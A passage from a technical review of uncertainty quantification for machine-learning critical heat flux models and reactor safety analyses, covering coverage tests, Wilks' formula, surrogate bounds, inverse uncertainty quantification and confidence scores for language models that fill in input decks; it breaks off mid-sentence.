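### Holding back whole experiments

Like Furlong and colleagues, Cazzola and colleagues chose their test points at random. The model then often only has to interpolate between nearby training points from the same experiment, which it would not have in a reactor calculation.

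It is better to hold back every measurement from one source, train on the rest, and repeat this for each source. Sources that used the same test rig should be held back together. The engineer should report coverage for each source as well as the total, because the largest source supplies 21% of the benchmark data and could hide failures in the smaller ones.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets and measures how much the way the data are split affects the intervals. One dataset contains simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines, and the models predict how many cycles each engine has left. When conformal widths were set using engines that the model had not trained on, 95% intervals covered 96% of the values for new engines.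 Using randomly chosen readings instead reduced coverage to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst-covered group of readings. It also made the intervals about a quarter narrower, so the flawed version would have looked more precise.

Holding back whole sources reduces the test's statistical power. Errors within one source tend to have the same sign, so 200 measurements from four sources are closer to four independent tests than to 200. The calculations below treat every measurement as independent, so they are optimistic.

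### Measuring coverage

Coverage is

coverage = (1/n) × Σ [lower bound ≤ y ≤ upper bound],

where n is the number of held-back measurements and the bracket equals 1 if the measurement y is inside its interval and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose 181 of 200 measurements fall inside their 95% intervals. If the true coverage were 95%, the expected number would be 190, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 3.1. The shortfall of nine is about 2.9 standard deviations. A shortfall at least this large would occur in only about 0.6% of tests, so the claim of 95% coverage fails.

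A small test can't settle whether the intervals are correct. If 18 of 20 measurements fall inside their 95% intervals, coverage is only 90%, but correct intervals would give coverage this low or lower about a quarter of the time.

Conformal intervals can fall short of their intended coverage partly because of which calibration points happened to be selected. With 99 calibration points, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a result of 181 out of 200 doesn't prove that the analyst applied the method wrongly. It is still good evidence that these particular intervals are too narrow. The analyst can recalibrate with more data but then needs fresh measurements for the next test.

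For critical heat flux, the engineer should also count the measurements above and below the interval separately. With a symmetrical 95% interval, about five of 200 measurements should fall below the lower bound. If ten fall below and none above, coverage is still 95%, but measurements fall below the bound that protects the fuel twice as often as expected.

### Measuring width

Coverage alone is easy to game. An interval from 0 to 20 MW/m² around every prediction would contain every measurement in the benchmark database but be useless. Someone could hit the 95% target exactly by giving that interval to 19 of every 20 points and an interval of zero width to the last one. Intervals can also be too wide without any intent to cheat. In one version of the tests by Lawal and colleagues, a Gaussian process covered every extrapolated point in a ship-engine dataset, but its intervals were about twice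 as wide as the whole range of the data.

The simplest measure is the average width:

average width = (1/n) × Σ (upper bound − lower bound).

Critical heat flux varies so widely that a relative measure of interval width is more useful than an absolute one. The relative half-width is (upper bound − lower bound) / (2 × prediction). For a prediction of 2.0 with an interval of 1.8 to 2.2, it is 10%.

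The Winkler score combines width and coverage, and lower scores are better. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty if the measurement falls outside the interval. The penalty is 2/α times the distance to the nearer bound, where α is the allowed share of misses. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40.

If the interval is 1.8 to 2.2 and the measurement is 1.7, the score is 0.4 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.4. An interval of 1.6 to 2.4 would have scored 0.8. If the narrow intervals miss by 0.1 in one case out of 20, they average 0.6, which is better than the wide intervals' 0.8. If they miss by that much in one case out of ten, both average 0.8.

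A good Winkler score doesn't guarantee adequate coverage. When Lawal and colleagues tested models under conditions mildly different from those in training, a method based on decision trees had the best average rank on this score, but its 95% intervals covered only 81% of the measurements.

### Plotting calibration

Intervals can have the right coverage at 95% and the wrong coverage at other levels. To check them all, the engineer calculates

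z = (measured − predicted) / predicted standard deviation

for every held-back measurement. If the predicted standard deviations are right and the errors are normal, the z values follow a standard normal distribution. Furlong and colleagues plot the share of z values below each level against the share that a normal distribution would give. A well-calibrated model produces a diagonal line. If the right-hand end of the curve falls below the diagonal, the stated uncertainties are too small, and if it rises above, they are too large. At the left-hand end the signs are reversed. That end matters more for critical heat flux because it shows the measurements that lie far below the prediction.

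For methods that give no standard deviation, the engineer can build 50%, 80% and 95% intervals and compare their coverage with those percentages. If a model's standard deviations are half as large as they should be, these intervals contain about 26%, 48% and 67% of the true values.

Furlong and colleagues also recommend looking at the size and spread of the uncertainties. A model that gives every prediction the same uncertainty can produce a good calibration curve, but the user can't tell its reliable predictions from its unreliable ones.

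### Repeating the test by region

Suppose a test set has 180 points at ordinary flow and 20 at low flow. The intervals contain 176 of the ordinary points and 14 of the low-flow points, or 190 out of 200. That is 95%, so the model passes. But coverage is 98% at ordinary flow and only 70% at low flow, which is the region that matters in an accident. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since correct intervals would miss six or more of 20 points only about once in 3,000 tests.

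The remedy is to calculate coverage separately for each region and report the lowest value:

worst-region coverage = minimum over regions of (points covered in region / points in region).

The engineer has to choose the regions before seeing the results, because it is too easy afterwards to draw boundaries that hide the failures. For critical heat flux, it would be sensible to use separate regions for dryout, departure from nucleate boiling and the transition between them, and then divide each by pressure and mass flux.

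Each region needs enough data. If the true coverage in a region is 85%, a test with 20 points would reveal the problem only about one time in three, while 100 points would reveal it about 19 times in 20. Lawal and colleagues count a group only if it has at least 15 points, which is enough to find only gross failures.

In their tests under mildly different conditions, most methods' intervals covered the true value 5 to 10 percentage points less often in the worst group than on average. A deep ensemble, for example, had 91% coverage overall and 81% in its worst group. The gap was smaller for a Gaussian process with conformal scaling, which had 94% coverage overall and 90% in its worst group.

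### Critical heat flux models trained for coverage

In February 2026, Cazzola and colleagues tested whether a network learns the physical regimes better if its training includes uncertainty. They used 80% of their 22,872 filtered measurements for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test, with every source represented in proportion. The target coverage was 95%.

The baseline was a network trained only to predict critical heat flux. The team added conformal intervals to it after training, using 300 calibration points, and compared the result with three kinds of network that learned their uncertainty during training. The table gives the basic version of each. The half-widths are averages over all the data, including the training points.

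| Method | Root-mean-square error | Test coverage | Average relative half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with constant-width conformal intervals | 10.1% | 93.1% | 31.4% |
| Baseline with scaled conformal intervals | 10.1% | 96.9% | 22.8% |
| Network that predicts a mean and a variance | 10.8% | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| Network that predicts a value and both bounds | 10.1% | 96.0% | 24.0% |
| Bayesian network | 11.1% | 95.6% | 17.5% |

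The Bayesian network gave the narrowest intervals and still met the target. Training for coverage did not make the predictions more accurate, since none of the networks had a lower error than the baseline.

Constant-width intervals can reach 95% coverage on average without adapting to different conditions, although too many of their misses then fall in the difficult regions. Cazzola and colleagues are therefore unconvincing when they attribute the intervals' low coverage to this inability to adapt. With 300 calibration points, chance alone moves the actual coverage by more than a percentage point either way, so a shortfall of 1.9 points is unremarkable.

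The networks weren't given the boundaries between boiling regimes, yet their intervals widened at outlet qualities between 0.25 and 0.5, where departure from nucleate boiling gives way to dryout. The Bayesian network's half-widths were mostly 5% to 30% at lower qualities and reached 60% within this range. The widening fits the physics, but the study doesn't report coverage by regime, so the intervals may still be too narrow in the transition. In one version of the mean-and-variance network, the few misses were concentrated at low predicted critical heat fluxes, where the fuel has the least room for error.

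The study's calibration error, as defined, compares the overall distribution of the predictions with that of the measurements. It doesn't use the intervals, so the baseline network could score an almost perfect 0.005 before it had any. Another score, called uncertainty calibration, is 100% when a measurement equals the prediction and falls to zero at the edge of the interval. Correct 95% intervals would average about 60% if the errors were normal, and making them wider would raise the score. The network with the widest intervals had the highest score, 85.5%.

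### Why accident calculations leave the data

Even a perfect result on held-back tube data is little evidence that the intervals hold in conditions nobody measured. In a large pipe break, the pressure collapses within seconds and the flow through the core can stall or reverse. Each input may stay within its measured range even though no experiment has tested that combination.

Rod bundles also differ from single tubes in geometry. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) lists flow between neighbouring channels, losses at spacer grids and the effect of unheated parts, none of which exist in a single tube. Too few public bundle measurements exist to train an accurate model on them alone, so the study applies tube-trained models to a reference bundle in the CTF code. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) extends such tests to a range of bundles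 and measures how far their conditions lie from the tube data. Using a tube-trained model for reactor fuel requires a test of this kind, with coverage measured on the bundle data.

Tests in other fields suggest that the intervals could fail badly. Lawal and colleagues trained models on one part of each dataset and tested them beyond it, for instance on older concrete, faster ships or a new type of engine fault. On random splits within the training range, conformal 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. In the hardest tests, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. Choosing better settings on the original data did not reliably help.

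Models based on decision trees did especially badly because their predictions stop changing outside the range of the training data. In one test, models trained on the heating needs of buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% predicted those of buildings with a ratio of 40%. Two of the tree-based models predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, the same as at 25%, when the correct average was 25.4. The tree-based models' intervals contained the correct value for 2% to 4% of the buildings. Conformal calibration could not fix this because it had set the interval widths using data that the models predicted well. The good results of tree-based models in the first phase of the critical heat flux benchmark are therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for an accident calculation.

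A deep ensemble should give some warning where it has no data, because its networks can disagree there. But the networks may also all extend a trend in the same wrong direction. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's intervals usually widened where its errors were larger, but not by enough, and their coverage averaged only 60%.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built ensembles of 100 neural networks to predict the energy of carbon atoms and tested them on crystals stretched or compressed by up to 10%. The energy of diamond should rise as it is stretched, but the predictions levelled off. Most of the correct values for diamond lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. In other cases, the spread stayed constant or shrank as the errors grew. The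 team did not calibrate the spread, but multiplying it by a constant would not make it grow with the errors in these cases.

### Detecting extrapolation

The simplest check is a range limit on every input. If the training data cover pressures from 0.1 to 20 megapascals, the tool flags any pressure outside that range. This takes almost no effort but misses gaps inside the range. For example, the training data may include low flow and high pressure separately but never together.

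A distance check can find many of these gaps. One common version is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the list of new inputs, m is their average in the training data, and S is their covariance matrix. It accounts for the scale of each input and for correlations between them. It can still miss a hole in the middle of the data, which the distance to the nearest training points would reveal. The analyst can set the alarm at the distance that 99% of held-back points from the training range stay below, which gives about 1% false alarms there.

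Weighted conformal prediction builds a similar check into the interval. It gives calibration points more weight if they resemble the new conditions, and returns an infinite interval if too few do. A useful warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each point. If ten of 100 points have equal weight and the rest have none, the effective size is ten. On the five datasets where Lawal and colleagues tested true extrapolation, the method returned an infinite interval for 98% of points on average. This was the right response, but the few finite intervals it gave could miss the true value. For concrete, it gave finite intervals in 3% of cases, and only 67% of those contained the true value.

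Ensemble spread is the third option. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), a study of plasma stability in fusion machines, divides the spread for a new case by the average spread on validation data. A ratio of 3 means the networks disagree three times as much as usual. Prediction errors rose with the spread, but the intervals covered too few of the most extreme cases.

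Small changes are hard to detect this way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested models of car aerodynamics on unfamiliar body shapes and measured the probability that an unfamiliar car gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. For a deep ensemble, this probability was 0.883 for estate cars, whose rear differs strongly from the training shapes, but only 0.562 for a more similar body style.

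None of these checks can detect a change that leaves the model's inputs the same. Two places in a reactor can have the same pressure, mass flux and outlet quality but different critical heat fluxes because one is just behind a spacer grid. Lawal and colleagues saw a comparable failure with an air-quality sensor. At most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range of any one input, yet coverage fell to between 71% and 92%, depending on the method. Only new measurements can reveal such a change. A few may be enough for a warning, because coverage generally fell most where the prediction errors had grown most.

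### What the tool should do when a check triggers

A tool that detects extrapolation should never return a number that looks like a normal result. It should report which check triggered and for which inputs, then switch to a fallback that the analyst chose in advance. For critical heat flux, the fallback could be an established correlation used within its valid range and with its own uncertainty, or a deliberately low value. The tool should not move the input back to the edge of the data without reporting the change.

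A system code may run the model many thousands of times in one accident calculation, so stopping at every alarm is impractical. The code can instead continue with the fallback and record the time and place of each alarm. The switch to the fallback should be gradual, because a sudden jump in critical heat flux could disrupt the numerical solution.

The engineer then looks at where and when the alarms occurred. A few alarms in a cool part of the core, long after the cladding temperature peaks, may not matter. If they cluster in the hottest channel just before the peak, the figure of merit depends on the fallback, and the machine-learning model's test results no longer support that figure. The engineer then has to justify the fallback for those conditions, obtain measurements that cover them, or use another method.

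## Carrying the uncertainty through to the safety limit

The legal limit applies to the cladding temperature, so an interval around a predicted critical heat flux does not show that a plant is safe. To connect the two, the analyst runs the system code many times, varying all the uncertain inputs together, and bounds the resulting temperatures.

### The standard procedure

1. List the inputs whose values are uncertain, including plant conditions and the coefficients of the physics models.
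2. Give each input a probability distribution.
3. Draw a random value for every input. Together these values describe one possible accident. Repeat for as many runs as the analysis needs.
4. Run the code once for each set of values and record the figure of merit.
5. Sort the results and choose one of the highest as the bound.

*Validation of Forward Propagation of Uncertainties in Thermal Hydraulic Safety Analysis* (Chiesa, 2025) applied this procedure to a medium-sized pipe break in the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF), a scaled-down Japanese model of a pressurized water reactor. Chiesa ran RELAP5 once with nominal input values and 93 times with random ones. The uncertain inputs included the discharge coefficient of the break, the pressure in an emergency water tank, the heat transfer area of the steam generator tubes and the flow resistance of the core's spacer grids.

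The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Each run gives one random draw of the peak temperature, whether the analyst varies five inputs or fifty, and the statistics use only those temperatures.

When the code uses a machine-learning model to predict critical heat flux, the model's error becomes one more uncertain input. For each run, the analyst can draw one relative error from the model's errors on held-out data and apply it to every prediction. If the draw is −9%, the run uses 91% of the predicted critical heat flux throughout. Drawing a new error at every time step would let high and low errors cancel out, which would usually make the temperatures vary too little from run to run.

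### Wilks' formula

The number of runs comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let T95 be the unknown temperature that 95% of the possible outcomes stay below. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a result below T95, so all n runs do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. The largest result is too low to serve as a bound only in that case. For 95% confidence, the analyst needs

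1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 runs.

The second-largest result is too low if none or only one of the runs exceeds T95. The condition is then

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 0.052 for 92 runs and just under 0.05 for 93. The same reasoning gives 124 runs for the third-largest result, 153 for the fourth and 181 for the fifth. The formula assumes independent draws but nothing about the shape of the temperature distribution.

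The analyst has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose someone does 59 runs, dislikes the result, adds 34 more and reports the lower of the two bounds. Each bound alone has 95% confidence, but choosing the lower one after seeing both reduces the confidence to about 92.5%.

If the code tends to crash in the most severe cases, leaving out the crashed runs removes the highest temperatures. A safe approach is to count each crash as hotter than every completed run. With one crash in 93 runs, the highest completed result then ranks second overall and still gives a 95/95 bound. GRS (2025), the German reactor safety organisation, has added guidance on crashes and sample sizes to the validation manual of its ATHLET code.

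### The formula in plant analyses

Westinghouse has analysed large pipe breaks at many operating plants with a method based on this formula. Shockling (2015), in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, used 2,725 of the resulting peak cladding temperatures to test it. He treated them as the complete set of possible outcomes, so he knew the true 95th percentile, 966 °C. He then simulated 10,000 analyses for each sample size by drawing results at random.

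| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average bound | Standard deviation of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 1,049 °C | 56 K |
| 124 | Third largest | 1,015 °C | 34 K |
| 181 | Fifth largest | 1,004 °C | 25 K |

About 5% of the bounds were below 966 °C at every sample size, as the formula predicts. With only 59 runs, the average bound was 83 K too high, which is a large overestimate. More runs brought the bound closer to the true value, and the bounds that fell below 966 °C missed by less. But an operator can't count on extra runs to lower the bound, because it rose in more than a tenth of the simulated analyses when the sample grew from 59 runs.

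US rules limit oxidation as well as temperature. In Shockling's test, the largest values from 59 runs bounded both quantities in only 92% of analyses. The analyst can make a joint 95/95 statement about two quantities by using the largest value of each from 93 runs.

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a pressurized water reactor, uses a best-estimate method for large breaks and reports a 95th-percentile peak cladding temperature. For small breaks, it follows the older approach of Appendix K. That calculation starts from 102% of nominal power and adds 20% to the decay heat, but it puts no statistical bound on the result, so the two margins don't mean the same thing.

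### Wilks bounds and conformal bounds

Like Wilks' method, conformal prediction sorts a sample and takes one of its highest values, but the sample is a model's errors on held-back data. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that the split version is closely related to Wilks' method. But the usual conformal guarantee is weaker than a 95/95 statement. In the earlier example with 99 held-back errors, the 95th smallest has only about a 56% chance of covering at least 95% of new cases.

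Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, gives the rank for the stronger statement. The analyst finds the largest k for which

P(at most k of n errors exceed the true 95th percentile) ≤ 0.05

and takes the (n − k)th smallest error. For n = 99, the probability is 3.9% for k = 1 and 12.2% for k = 2. The analyst therefore uses k = 1 and takes the 98th smallest error.

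| Held-back errors | Rank for 95% coverage on average | Rank for a 95/95 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 57th | 59th |
| 99 | 95th | 98th |
| 999 | 950th | 961st |

The stronger statement needs at least 59 errors, the same minimum as Wilks' formula, whereas the average guarantee needs only 19. It also widens the interval. In the earlier example, the 95th smallest relative error was 12%. If the 98th were 15%, the interval around a prediction of 2.0 MW/m² would grow from 1.76–2.24 to 1.70–2.30. With 999 errors, the two ranks are relatively close together, so the extra confidence widens the interval only a little.

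In a Wilks analysis, a computer draws the inputs independently from distributions the analyst specified, but the resulting bound covers only what the code would calculate. Conformal errors from experiments include the difference between the model and reality, but only for cases that resemble the experiments.

### When a surrogate replaces the code

Suppose a surrogate model replaces the system code and the largest of 59 surrogate results is 1,120 °C. The analyst also runs the original code on 59 random input sets not used in training. In these runs, the code's temperature exceeds the surrogate's by at most 45 K. Adding this to the largest surrogate result gives 1,165 °C, which is 39 K below the limit of 1,204 °C. The sum is not a 95/95 bound, even though both of its parts are.

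The code's result can exceed 1,165 °C only if the surrogate's result exceeds 1,120 °C or its error exceeds 45 K. Each may happen in up to 5% of cases, so one or the other may happen in up to 10%. Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too low because of an unlucky sample, so the chance that at least one is too low is up to 10%. The calculation therefore guarantees only a 90/90 statement.

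To guarantee 95/95, the analyst can halve both allowances and use two 97.5/97.5 bounds. Each then needs

1 − 0.975ⁿ ≥ 0.975,

or 146 samples. This works even if the surrogate is least accurate in the hottest cases, because the argument doesn't assume that the error and the temperature are independent. The held-back cases must come from the same input distributions as the surrogate runs. The bounds will probably also rise, because the largest of 146 results is usually higher than the largest of 59. The 39 K margin may not survive.

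The 146 surrogate runs take seconds, but the error bound needs 146 runs of the original code in addition to those used for training. The analyst could have obtained a 95/95 bound from 59 runs of the original code without any surrogate.

A less even split helps a little. Because the surrogate is fast, the analyst can run it a million times and determine its 99th percentile almost exactly. The error bound then needs to cover only 96% of cases with 95% confidence, and this takes 74 code runs. No split can bring the number below 59, because the error bound must still cover at least 95% of cases with at least 95% confidence.

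### When a surrogate is still worth having

A surrogate is therefore not worth building for a single 95/95 bound, and it doesn't usually make the bound tighter. In Shockling's data, the standard deviation of the peak temperature was 128 K. If the temperatures were normally distributed, moving from the 95th to the 97.5th percentile would add 40 K before the analyst added any surrogate error. By comparison, a direct analysis with 181 code runs was only 38 K too high on average.

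A surrogate is better used to search for the worst break. Running the original code 59 times for each of 30 break sizes would take 1,770 runs. The surrogate can rank the sizes first, so that the analyst runs the code only on the few that look worst. The final bound then comes from the code, and the surrogate's error matters only if it leaves the worst break out of those few.

A surrogate can also show which inputs most affect the result. Analysts did this long before neural networks, using simple fitted formulas called response surfaces. An early study in the NRC's online library fitted twelve such surfaces for peak cladding temperature from 134 code runs and found that seven inputs dominated the result. The surfaces agreed well, but they were all fitted to the same runs, so their agreement doesn't prove they were accurate. *Response Surface Modeling of a Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident*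 (French, 2010) checked the surface's adequacy and compared the approach with order statistics, the family of methods that includes Wilks' formula.

A surrogate can also be worth training if it will be reused. If an owner repeats an analysis with the same input distributions, for instance to compare several ways of operating a pump, one set of training runs can serve all the repeats. Each change that the surrogate has not seen needs new held-back runs. Finally, surrogates are useful for inferring input distributions from experiments, because some of the statistical methods for this need many thousands of evaluations.

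### Inferring input distributions from experiments

The results of sampling are only as reliable as the distributions in step 2. Analysts can take the spread of a tank's pressure from plant records, but nobody can directly measure the uncertainty of a coefficient in a model of boiling or friction. Experts have traditionally estimated it, but safety authorities often question such estimates (Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin, 2025, *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety?*).

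The alternative is inverse uncertainty quantification, which works backwards from measurements. The analyst multiplies a physics model in the code by an adjustable factor λ and compares

measured value − calculated value(λ)

across many experiments. Values of λ that bring the two close together are plausible, and their spread becomes the input distribution for the plant analysis.

ATRIUM, an OECD project with 21 institutions from 11 countries, tested how well this works. Of two earlier projects, PREMIUM found that the results depended heavily on the user, and SAPIUM produced a guideline but did not apply it. ATRIUM's first exercise concerned critical flow, the highest rate at which water and steam can escape through a break. The second concerned heat transfer after the critical heat flux is exceeded, and the third was the LSTF pipe break that Chiesa analysed.

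Each team had to check its distributions by running them back through the code. A team passed if at least 95% of the measurements fell inside the calculated 95/95 intervals. In the first two exercises, only hierarchical methods passed. These methods assume that the best λ differs from one experiment to the next and estimate how much it varies. One-level methods estimate a single best value and its uncertainty.

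Suppose, for example, that the best λ in 100 experiments averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A one-level method estimates the average, whose standard error is 0.1 / √100 = 0.01, and gives a 95% range of about 0.98 to 1.02. More experiments make this range even narrower. But a new experiment, or a real accident, will have its own λ, which could easily be 0.85. A hierarchical method gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.2 for that λ, and more data don't shrink the range to zero.

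Ghione and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA analysed critical flow with the CATHARE code. Their multiplier for flashing, the sudden boiling of water as its pressure drops, had a median of 1.41 and a 95% range of 0.53 to 3.72. The range for wall friction was 0.50 to 1.93. An expert might have hesitated to propose ranges this wide.

They then ran CATHARE 93 times for each experiment. The range from the lowest to the highest result contained the measurement in 272 of 275 experiments, or 98.9%. The range of 93 random draws contains 97.9% on average, so the distributions look slightly too wide, if anything. The check was easier to pass because it used the same experiments that had produced the distributions, but a separate set of experiments also fell entirely within the intervals.

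Choosing experiments still requires judgment. CEA left out tests with very short nozzles because the flow through them depends strongly on the exact throat diameter and CATHARE has difficulty modelling them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the plant break resembles a longer nozzle. But some teams dropped experiments because their code did not simulate them well enough, and leaving out the worst predictions can make the inferred uncertainty too small. In the second exercise, four teams rated the THTF experiments the least representative of the available data, while three rated them the most representative.

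NEA's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification* reports that the project held its final meeting in November 2025 and that the final report is still in preparation. The practical lessons for analysts so far are to use a hierarchical method and to record why they included or left out each experiment.

### Why sampling cannot cover a wrong input

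Inverse methods estimate the uncertainty of the physics models. Ghione and colleagues list plant geometry and the user's modelling choices as separate sources of uncertainty. The distributions inferred by inverse methods and the sampling error don't account for a hallucinated number in an input deck.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent enters 0.06 m² for the flow area of an emergency injection line when the drawing gives 0.05 m². Too much water reaches the core in the calculation, and every peak temperature comes out 60 K too low. All the runs share the mistake, as with the wrong pipe diameter described earlier, so the bound is also 60 K too low and the spread is unchanged. With the surrogate from the earlier example, the analysis gives 1,165 °C and passes, but the correct figure of 1,225 °C exceeds the limit. The surrogate's error bound is still 45 K because the surrogate was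 trained on runs of the same wrong input deck and reproduces them accurately.

If a mistake lowers every calculated temperature, more runs make the bound more likely to fall below the true 95th percentile. As a rough estimate from Shockling's results, assuming the bounds are normally distributed, a 44 K error would put about a quarter of the 59-run bounds below that percentile, compared with about 60% of the 181-run bounds. The smaller sample does better only because its bound is usually much too high to begin with, and a larger sample removes that extra margin.

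The analyst could give the area an uncertainty range, as Chiesa's exercise did for the geometry of the break nozzle, using expert judgment because detailed design data were missing. Such a range accounts for doubt about a value that is roughly right, but not for a larger error. For example, a tolerance of 2% around 0.06 m² does not include 0.05 m².

Including the chance of a hallucination in the sampling does not help either. If the analyst assumes that the agent gets this entry wrong 0.5% of the time, there is only a 26% chance that at least one of 59 runs will use a wrong area. A 95/95 bound is also designed to leave out the worst 5% of outcomes, so it can leave out a mistake with a probability of 0.5%, however large its effect. But if the deck is wrong, it is wrong in every accident that the analysis considers, so the mistake is not a rare event in a varying plant.

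Comparison with experiments can even hide an input error. Suppose the input deck for a critical flow test contains a break area that is 20% too large. The code calculates 120 kg/s, but the experimenters measured 100 kg/s, so the analyst infers a flow multiplier of 0.83. The calculation now matches the measurement and looks validated. Applied to a plant deck with the correct area, the same multiplier makes the break flow 17% too low, and the simulated reactor keeps more of its cooling water than a real one would. Other experiments with correct decks might expose the mistake, because they would give a multiplier near 1.

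No such measurements exist for a large break in a real plant. Someone has to compare the 0.06 in the deck with the 0.05 on the drawing.

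## Judging how far to trust a number from a language model

Comparing all 400 entries of an input deck with the drawings can take nearly as long as typing them in. Engineers could save much of that time if they knew which entries were doubtful. Researchers have proposed several confidence scores for this purpose. The scores can flag many random errors, but they usually miss errors the model makes every time.

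### Calibration and ranking

A useful score has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. It also has to rank right answers above wrong ones. To measure calibration, the analyst sorts the answers into bins by score and adds up

share of answers in the bin × |average score − share right|.

The total is the expected calibration error. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

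Suppose a model is right 82% of the time. If it always states 98% confidence, its calibration error is 0.16 and its Brier score is 0.173. If it always states 82%, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.148, but a reviewer still can't tell which answers to check because they all have the same confidence score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns about constant scores.

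### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that after "4." it assigns 80% to "6", 15% to "2" and 5% to "4". The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.61. If the probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, it would be 0.11. Low entropy means that one token has most of the probability.

The probability a language model gives an answer is different from the probability that the answer is right. The model splits probability between "4.6 MPa" and "46 bar" although they mean the same thing. A model that reasons before it answers has usually already written the number in its working, so it may copy the number with near certainty even if the working is wrong.

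Many providers also withhold these probabilities. An engineer can have a separate open model score the text instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty.

Token probabilities seem most useful for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that token entropy separates their right answers from their wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. A more capable model can have less reliable token probabilities. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.701 for GPT-5.2 and 0.626 for GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off for GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1-nano,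 a much smaller model, had an error of 0.096 in one field after training on the task. The task was judging social-science research, so these figures don't transfer to engineering.

### Confidence stated as a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the answer is only more generated text. Training teaches a model how people sound when they are confident, which is a poor guide to how often they are right.

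In tests, the quality of models' stated confidence ranges from good to useless. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Most models did well on the 50 mathematics questions, in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option, and their confidence on them was well calibrated.

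GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Larger models also scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Part of the improvement may come from accuracy, since a model that is right more often gets a better Brier score even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

Searching documents for a value is closer to what an agent does when it fills in a deck. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, so a reviewer could not have used those scores to decide what to check first. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time.

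Claude Fable 5 did better. When its stated confidence was 90% or more, that confidence averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of the answers were correct. When its stated confidence was 80% to 89%, 65% were correct, so the lower scores did mark riskier answers. Adding irrelevant documents reduced accuracy in the top group to 88.9%, while stated confidence there hardly changed. Sánchez warns that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the real gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

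Calibration also depends on the task, so an engineer can't apply a calibration result from one kind of question to another. On proof exercises, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But at the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

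Further training can improve or worsen a model's calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its chance of being right. The model became uncertain about most of the errors it had made confidently, with no loss of accuracy, though it still made some mistakes with moderate confidence. Ordinary training on human preferences can make a model give the same answer more consistently without making that answer more accurate.

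### Grouping repeated answers

An engineer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For text, the usual measure is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With ten answers per question, the method assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. Those tests used models such as LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old.

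Numbers need a different grouping rule. Suppose an agent has to find the gas pressure in an emergency water tank, and ten separate conversations return

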